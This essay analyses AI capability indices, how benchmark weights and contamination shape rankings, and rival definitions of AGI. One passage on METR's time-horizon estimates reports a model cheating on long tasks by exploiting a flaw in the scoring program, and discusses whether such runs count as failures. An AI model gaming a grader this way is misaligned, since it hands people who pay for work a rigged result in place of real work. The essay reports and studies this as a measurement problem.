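The method can't remove faults in the underlying tests either. Some scores come from developers, who may publish only flattering ones. Epoch AI limits this problem by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. It also sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, train for particular benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do. If so, ECI understates how far those models trail the leading closed ones.

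A single scale works even worse when it includes people as well as models. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds human results and notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for models. BabyVision, described earlier, is a clear example. No single difficulty rating for such a benchmark fits both groups, so the post's version of the index gives each test-taker four ability scores instead of one.

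### The Artificial Analysis index

The Intelligence Index uses a simpler method, a weighted average. Artificial Analysis runs every test itself and chooses the weights rather than estimating them from data. Version 5.0.1, from November 2026, has nine tests in four categories, and each category counts for 25%.

| Category | Test | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (long business projects) | 15% |
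| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA (office software workflows) | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf (questions about long documents) | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% |

AA-Omniscience counts as two scores, with 10% for correct answers and 5% for avoiding false ones when the model doesn't know.

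AA-Briefcase results must first be converted to a percentage because they are Elo ratings, which are based on head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,000 becomes 25%. A lead of 400 Elo points then adds 20 percentage points on the test and 3 points on the index. If the company had divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead could add 6 points to the index. The divisor therefore affects how much the test influences the index, which the table of weights doesn't show.

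### From version 4.0 to version 5

The index changed a great deal in 2026.

| Version | Month | Removed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt |
| 4.1 | June | IFBench | Newer versions of three tests |
| 4.2 | September | GPQA Diamond | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf |
| 4.3 | September | τ³-Banking, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
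| 5.0 | October | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, the original HLE | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond |

Version 4.0 cut the top score from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie*. Artificial Analysis (2026) described the June changes as part of a shift toward agentic workloads. Scores also rose slightly in August after the company replaced the models that grade some of the answers, but the ranking stayed largely the same.

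Scores within one version are much easier to compare. Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 at launch with 58. By mid-November, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* listed Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 65. Version 5.0.1 regraded CritPt for every model, but CritPt is only 10% of the score, so most of the seven-point difference is probably real.

Artificial Analysis has also moved weight to private tests to make the index harder to game. It put their share at 40% in version 4.2, double that of version 4.1, counting AA-Briefcase, AA-Omniscience and the hidden solutions to CritPt as private. AutomationBench-AA raised the share to 45% in version 4.3. The share reached 60% in version 5, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. This matches the weights, since FrontierCode 2.0 adds another 15%. These sets are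 at best semi-private for commercial models, which receive the tasks through an API.

### Does a bigger gap expose training for the tests?

IT之家 also reports that the gap between the best open-weight model and the overall leader grew from 3 points on version 4.3 to 12 on version 5. It concludes that the new index eliminated score inflation caused by practice on public questions.

The 12-point gap is between Opus 5.5, which scored 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, hadn't yet released that model's weights. The best models with published weights scored 32, which is 26 points below Opus 5.5.

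The scores on individual tests don't fit the explanation very well. If Kimi had relied mainly on practice with public questions, it should have lost most ground on the private tests, but the article reports the widest gaps on two public ones. Kimi scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, compared with 68% for Opus 5.5, and 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra. At a weight of 10%, HLE-Diamond alone accounts for about 3 of the 12 points between Kimi and Opus 5.5. Both tests were new when version 5 came out, so developers had had little time to train for them, and a test's age may matter more than whether it is private.

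The coding scores fit better. Kimi scored 67% on the public Terminal-Bench 4.0, the highest of any model, but only 25.5% on the private FrontierCode 2.0. Training for Terminal-Bench would explain this gap, but so would a tendency to write working code that maintainers wouldn't merge, since FrontierCode grades both whether code works and whether maintainers would merge it.

The change of tests could have widened the gap without any such training. Tests carried over from version 4.3 with the same tasks make up only 35% of the weight in version 5. A model relatively weak at science would have lost ground because science now counts for 25% instead of 20% and CritPt's easier problems no longer count.

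A better check would compare scores on public and private tasks from the same test, as Zhang and colleagues did with GSM8K and GSM1k. AutomationBench has a private set of 657 tasks as well as public material. If Kimi's score dropped much more than other models' scores from a public set to an equally difficult private set, that would be evidence of training for the public tasks.

### How weights can reverse a ranking

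Which model ranks first can depend on how the tests are weighted, even when no score changes. By Cognition's figures, Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, 45.5% to 42.8%. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard for Terminal-Bench-Science, Astra leads, 68.1% to 63.3%. An index of just these two tests could put either model first, depending on the weights.

| Weight on FrontierCode | Weight on Terminal-Bench-Science | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
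|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 54.4 | 55.5 |
| 70% | 30% | 50.8 | 50.4 |

The order changes when FrontierCode's weight passes 64%. In general, if one model leads by $d_1$ on the first test and the other leads by $d_2$ on the second, they tie when the first test's weight is

$$w_1 = \frac{d_2}{d_1 + d_2}$$

Here that is 4.8 divided by 7.5, or 64%. A software company could reasonably choose a higher weight, and a research laboratory a lower one. Since Artificial Analysis publishes its weights and the separate scores, buyers can recalculate the average with weights that suit their work.

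They should also check the reasoning setting. Opus 5.5 scores 23 points higher at maximum effort than at low effort, and its cost per task rises from \$0.98 to \$10.04. If 58 is its score at maximum effort, it scores about 35 at low effort, close to Claude Haiku 5.5's 36.

ECI has weights too, but they are harder to see. Splitting one benchmark into two halves of equal difficulty would roughly double its influence, although the questions would be the same. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using results on individual questions instead, but many test makers don't publish those.

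### Resetting the scale or linking it

Artificial Analysis can drop a saturated test immediately and still distinguish between the leading models because it resets its scale, but old scores then can't be compared with new ones. Globaia, a website that charts AI progress since 2023, switched from the Intelligence Index to ECI in November 2026 because version 5 of the index had rescored only the newest models.

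Artificial Analysis now also offers a linked scale, the Progress Index. The company's *AI Trends* describes it as an estimate based on item response theory, the family of methods that includes the Rasch model. IT之家 reports that the index covers major language models released since November 2022 and borrows from ECI's design. The Intelligence Index remains the company's main measure of current models.

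A linked scale still needs some tests that both older and newer models have taken, and those are often the public ones that developers have had longest to train on. Replacing all of them at once would break the link. Artificial Analysis could preserve it by running a few older models on each new private test while those models remain available, much as LiveXiv does with each new edition.

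## What do these scores say about the distance to AGI?

A linked scale can show which model is ahead and how fast the leaders are improving. Measuring their distance from AGI also requires knowing where AGI lies on the scale, and people who use the term don't agree on that.

The launch of GPT-6 Astra set off a public argument over whether AGI had arrived. In early September, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang announced that Astra had achieved AGI after training on 100,000 of his company's chips (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). Gary Marcus, a cognitive psychologist and prominent critic of AI hype, answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Marcus had a point about definitions, because at least four are in wide use and each requires different measurements,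 only some of which exist for Astra.

### Learning any skill as fast as a person

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill that people can, just as efficiently. Its website also gives a shorter definition, which requires only that a system match human learning efficiency. Because the shorter definition leaves out the word "any", it might be met by a system that learned puzzle games as fast as people do but could never learn to negotiate a contract. That system would clearly fail the longer definition.

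To apply the long definition, a tester would need a broad selection of skills to test, including some that take people months to learn, such as speaking a new language. The tester would also need to know how much relevant practice the system had already had.

ARC-AGI-3 supplies a small part of this. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels, which is good evidence that it learns efficiently within a game. But the games are short and alike in format, and Astra may have practiced on similar ones. The test also doesn't check whether Astra retains what it learned. Someone who works out a game will usually play it better a few days later, and that is part of what people mean by learning.

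### Ten abilities and a percentage

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its proficiency in them. Its list of ten abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built by studying which test results tend to rise and fall together across people. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system that scores all 100 counts as AGI.

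| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Neither model got any points for storing new long-term memories. In one example from that category, the model has to describe the main conflict in a film that the user showed it the weekend before.

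Hendrycks and colleagues give scores for only these two models on their project page. Astra came out nearly a year after they published the definition, but anyone could score it, because the definition specifies kinds of task instead of a fixed set of questions. Graders can write their own questions, which protects the test against contamination, but two graders may give the same model different scores.

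OpenAI announced Astra with results in areas such as software engineering, science, computer use and professional work. These results would help a grader fill in some of the rows, such as mathematics and reasoning, but the grader would learn little from them about whether Astra can keep a musical beat, react quickly or remember last week's conversation.

A score of 100 is also a higher bar than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that it describes someone who has mastered every area they test, which a college degree doesn't guarantee. A historian who has forgotten calculus and can't keep a rhythm would score below 100, though nobody would deny that she has general intelligence.

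A high total can also mislead. A system could score 90 points with nothing for memory storage, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it would suffer from a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), a response to the ten-ability definition, addresses this problem of adding abilities together. One alternative to the ordinary average is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. A single zero makes the result zero, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score 0%. If GPT-5 gained one point for memory storage, its score would jump to 49%. The geometric mean is therefore no better as a summary, and Hendrycks and colleagues sensibly recommend publishing the whole profile.

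### Levels of performance and generality

Google DeepMind prefers a series of stages to a single threshold. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposed "Levels of AGI", which rate a system's performance, generality and autonomy separately. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the performance levels, an "Emerging" system does at least as well as an unskilled person, a "Competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

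AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, rates as Virtuoso but narrow. General-purpose systems of about 2024 were only Emerging, according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). To count as Competent AGI, a system would have to reach the 50th percentile on most tasks.

A system can meet the Virtuoso standard on "most" tasks and still be weak on many others. If it reaches the 99th percentile on 60 of 100 tasks and the 5th percentile on the other 40, almost any skilled adult would beat it on those 40. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a related criticism by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who object that the scheme treats a system as either narrow or general, with nothing in between. They propose five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are.

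Placing Astra on these levels would require scores from skilled adults on the same tasks. Its 68.1% on Terminal-Bench-Science, for example, doesn't by itself show what percentage of scientists it would outperform.

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a more detailed plan for such comparisons, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

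A tester would give a system unpublished, independently checked tasks that each isolate one faculty. A large sample of people would then do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The result would be a profile showing the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty.

The earlier Levels scheme compares a system with skilled adults, whereas Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. Their taxonomy includes writing code, which most such adults can't do. A model could therefore easily beat the median person at coding and still be far worse than a typical programmer.

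But most people would fail to beat the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do so. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share would be larger, though still well below half. A system at exactly the median on everything would be more evenly capable than most people.

Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with three hypothetical systems and don't score a real one. They also report large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Astra's results on mathematics and games therefore cover only part of the profile. The calibration scores from Humanity's Last Exam compare a model's confidence with its accuracy, so they could be a starting point for measuring metacognition.

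The two ten-part schemes also differ in how they treat software that compensates for a weakness. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when developers use a huge context window to make up for missing long-term memory, and consider the resulting generality partly an illusion. Astra's compaction feature could therefore count as part of its memory under the first scheme and as a workaround under the second. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that a history test no longer measures a system's memory if the system can search the web during the test.

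### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter, which METR quotes, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition includes autonomy, which DeepMind rates separately. It requires memory and learning only as far as such work depends on them.

The result depends on how one measures "most". An economy might have 55 people in physical jobs earning \$30,000 a year each and 45 in office jobs earning \$60,000. A system that outperformed all the office workers and none of the physical workers would cover 62% of the work by wages but only 45% by number of workers.

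GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, tests part of this definition. Its tasks come from 44 occupations, and experienced professionals compare a model's finished work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. This is closer to real work than an exam is. But GDPval only includes tasks that a person can do at a computer, and, as in Terminal-Bench, somebody has already worked out what is needed. The comparison also counts a slightly worse report and a disastrous one as the same loss, although the difference would matter to an employer.

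OpenAI calls Astra state-of-the-art on professional work, which means it beats other models, but not necessarily the people who do that work now. A win rate against professionals would be more relevant to AGI, but even a very high one would not cover physical jobs or show that Astra can hold a job without supervision.

OpenAI has also used a looser definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Johnson, a critic quoted in the Australian technology magazine Information Age, asks which humans and "smarter at what?", and questions why economic value should set the threshold for general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues raise a similar objection to a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft to treat \$100 billion in profit as the mark of AGI. They point out that the iPhone earned billions without being intelligent.

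### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, the nonprofit behind the study of maintainers' reviews, measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model can complete. It first times people on each task. It then fits a curve to the model's results, roughly of the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

where $t$ is the time the task takes a person and $\beta$ is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is $h$, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

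Hours are easier to understand than points on an index, and the scale has no maximum. But the estimate becomes unstable when a model does well on even the longest tasks. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated.

For example, suppose a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks. On 16-hour tasks, it completes 45% legitimately and passes another 30% by cheating, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. The curve through these two results gives the following horizons.

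| Cheating counts as | Success on 16-hour tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 45% | 13 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Success | 75% | 256 hours | 7.7 hours |

When cheating counts as success, the model still succeeds more than 50% of the time on the longest tasks, so estimating its 50% horizon means extending the curve far beyond the tasks tested. The 80% horizon changes much less because it stays within the range of those tasks. It is also closer to what an employer would want, since few would accept work that fails half the time.

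By OpenAI's definition, cheating should count as failure, because someone who pays for work and gets a rigged test has received nothing. But a model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting every such run as a failure may understate its ability. The low figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore safer to cite, while the high one depends too heavily on the curve to tell us much.

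Even a precise horizon wouldn't give a distance to AGI, because none of the four definitions specifies a number of hours. It also wouldn't show whether the skill extends to kinds of work that METR didn't test.

### Do the scores carry over to real work?

Two studies from earlier sections suggest that high scores often overstate what agents can do. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and expert reviewers rejected both AI-written research papers despite the agents' competent engineering. In both studies, the agents did the checkable part of the job but fell short on something a professional would notice. The studies used models older than Astra, so the gap may now be smaller.

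A model can produce work that experts value even if it scores low on a very hard test. Astra scored 3% on FrontierMath Erdős, and in further attempts it also disproved a conjecture from 1931. A high score on a narrow test can exaggerate how much valuable work a model can do.

Psychologists would treat both cases as questions of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well makers of language-model benchmarks deal with it. They used a keyword search to narrow 46,114 papers from leading AI and language-processing conferences to 2,189, then a language model to narrow those to 522. A team of 29 experts read the remaining papers and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

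Of these papers, 78% defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About a third compared models with a human baseline, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half gave any evidence that the test was valid.

Bean and colleagues recommend that test makers define the ability they want to measure, keep unrelated skills from affecting the score, choose tasks that represent the whole range of that ability, and state the limits of any data they reuse. They also recommend preparing for contamination, using statistics to compare models, analyzing errors, and explaining why the test is a valid measure.

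They apply this advice to GSM8K and judge it a generally valid test of school mathematics. They are less comfortable with treating it as a test of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading and arithmetic. People can overextend claims about ARC-AGI-3 in the same way. A high score supports the claim that a model learns unfamiliar grid games efficiently. Before extending that claim to learning in general, one would want to know whether models that score higher also learn other things faster, such as an unfamiliar piece of office software.

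The review covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out many tests that companies and nonprofits published themselves, and its percentages don't describe the newer benchmarks in this field. Usually only one expert assessed each paper. When two did, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exact figures are therefore rough, but 16% is low enough that the point about statistics would hold even with a sizable error.

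### The residual gap

ARC Prize bases its tests on the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, meaning the many things that are easy for people but hard for AI (ARC Prize, 2025). It wants to use future versions of the test to shrink this gap towards zero. If AGI means being able to learn any skill a person can, one such task is enough to show that a system isn't AGI.

The argument is valid for that definition but much weaker for the others. Under OpenAI's charter, a model that can't follow a line through a tangle could still be AGI if little paid work depends on that skill, and DeepMind's Levels only require a system to be able to do most tasks. Even with ARC Prize's definition, some failures shouldn't count. A blind person can't solve a printed maze, but no one would conclude that they lack general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues likewise allow that a system may not need every sense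 to behave intelligently.

A tester also has to check that the gap is real. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game when researchers changed its harness, so the original failure was weak evidence of whether the model could learn the game. And "easy for people" should mean that most people find the task easy, which is doubtful for a game that only two of 14 players finished.

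There are surprisingly few clear examples of tasks that people find easy and Astra does badly. Astra finished few of its Witness runs, but the human baseline came from the research team, who may be unusually good at the games. BabyVision would be a better example because adults find it easy, but the published comparison predates Astra. Remembering new things over weeks may well be another gap, though nobody has yet published a good measurement of it for Astra.

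A model that beats a test has closed the gap that test measured, but other gaps may remain. Even if Astra had won all 55 semi-private games, it might still fail about 5% of games of the same kind, because a system with that failure rate has roughly a 6% chance of winning 55 in a row. This calculation covers only grid games, so it puts no upper limit on how many other tasks that people find easy the model would fail.

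A reader's comment on the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge compares ARC-AGI to Karl Popper's account of science, in which evidence can refute a theory but never prove it. That seems the right way to use the test, but this view fits poorly with ARC Prize's claim that ARC-AGI is the only benchmark that measures progress towards general intelligence. If the score can only rule AGI out, a rise from 0.5% to 62.7% doesn't mean that we have covered most of the distance to AGI.

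### Has the goal moved?

OpenAI says that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". That is accurate for the adapter harness, but the 62.7% score with the Standard harness leaves plenty of room for improvement. Saturating the benchmark means that a model has nearly reached the maximum score, which doesn't establish how close it is to AGI. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI used the result to declare an "AGI era", and that ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. The article adds that OpenAI revised five of its published metrics after the launch.

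Marcus was more positive about the model than his reply to Huang might suggest. In the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem quotes him as finding Astra impressive and citing several reports that it is a genuine advance. Marcus was also pleased that it builds symbolic models of its surroundings, which he had recommended for years. He objected to Huang's leap from there to AGI, which he called "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

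Forrester, a research and advisory company, agrees that Huang's claim sounded more like marketing than measurement. But it accuses Marcus, and independent critics generally, of moving the goalposts. Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, but he turned the debate to ten requirements from a bet, and Forrester considers several of those requirements closer to superintelligence.

This point has some merit. Marcus's 2022 definition, which *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes, asks for resourcefulness and reliability "comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". If the bet demands feats that hardly anyone could manage, failing it wouldn't show that a system falls short of that definition. But people can use a stricter standard for a bet than for a definition without changing their minds, as long as they state which one they are applying.

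The same charge could apply to ARC Prize, which has replaced its test twice as models caught up. It replies that its benchmarks have to advance along with AI capabilities. That defense is reasonable if its definition of intelligence stays fixed, and ARC Prize still cites Chollet's 2019 account.

ARC Prize doesn't say how many tests AI must beat before it would accept that a system is AGI. The implied threshold is the point when its designers can no longer find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. But failing to find such tasks could reflect the designers' limits as much as the system's strength.

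DeepMind's Levels partly avoid the problem, because a system can move up a level without anyone declaring that AGI has arrived. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that there is no formal procedure for changing the levels or the choice of benchmarks, and that Google DeepMind would have a large say in both.

The definition that Marcus signed predates Astra and comes with a scoring scheme. If independent graders applied it to Astra, the result would show which gaps in GPT-5's profile have closed. Either side would also find that result harder to dismiss than one based on a standard written after the launch.
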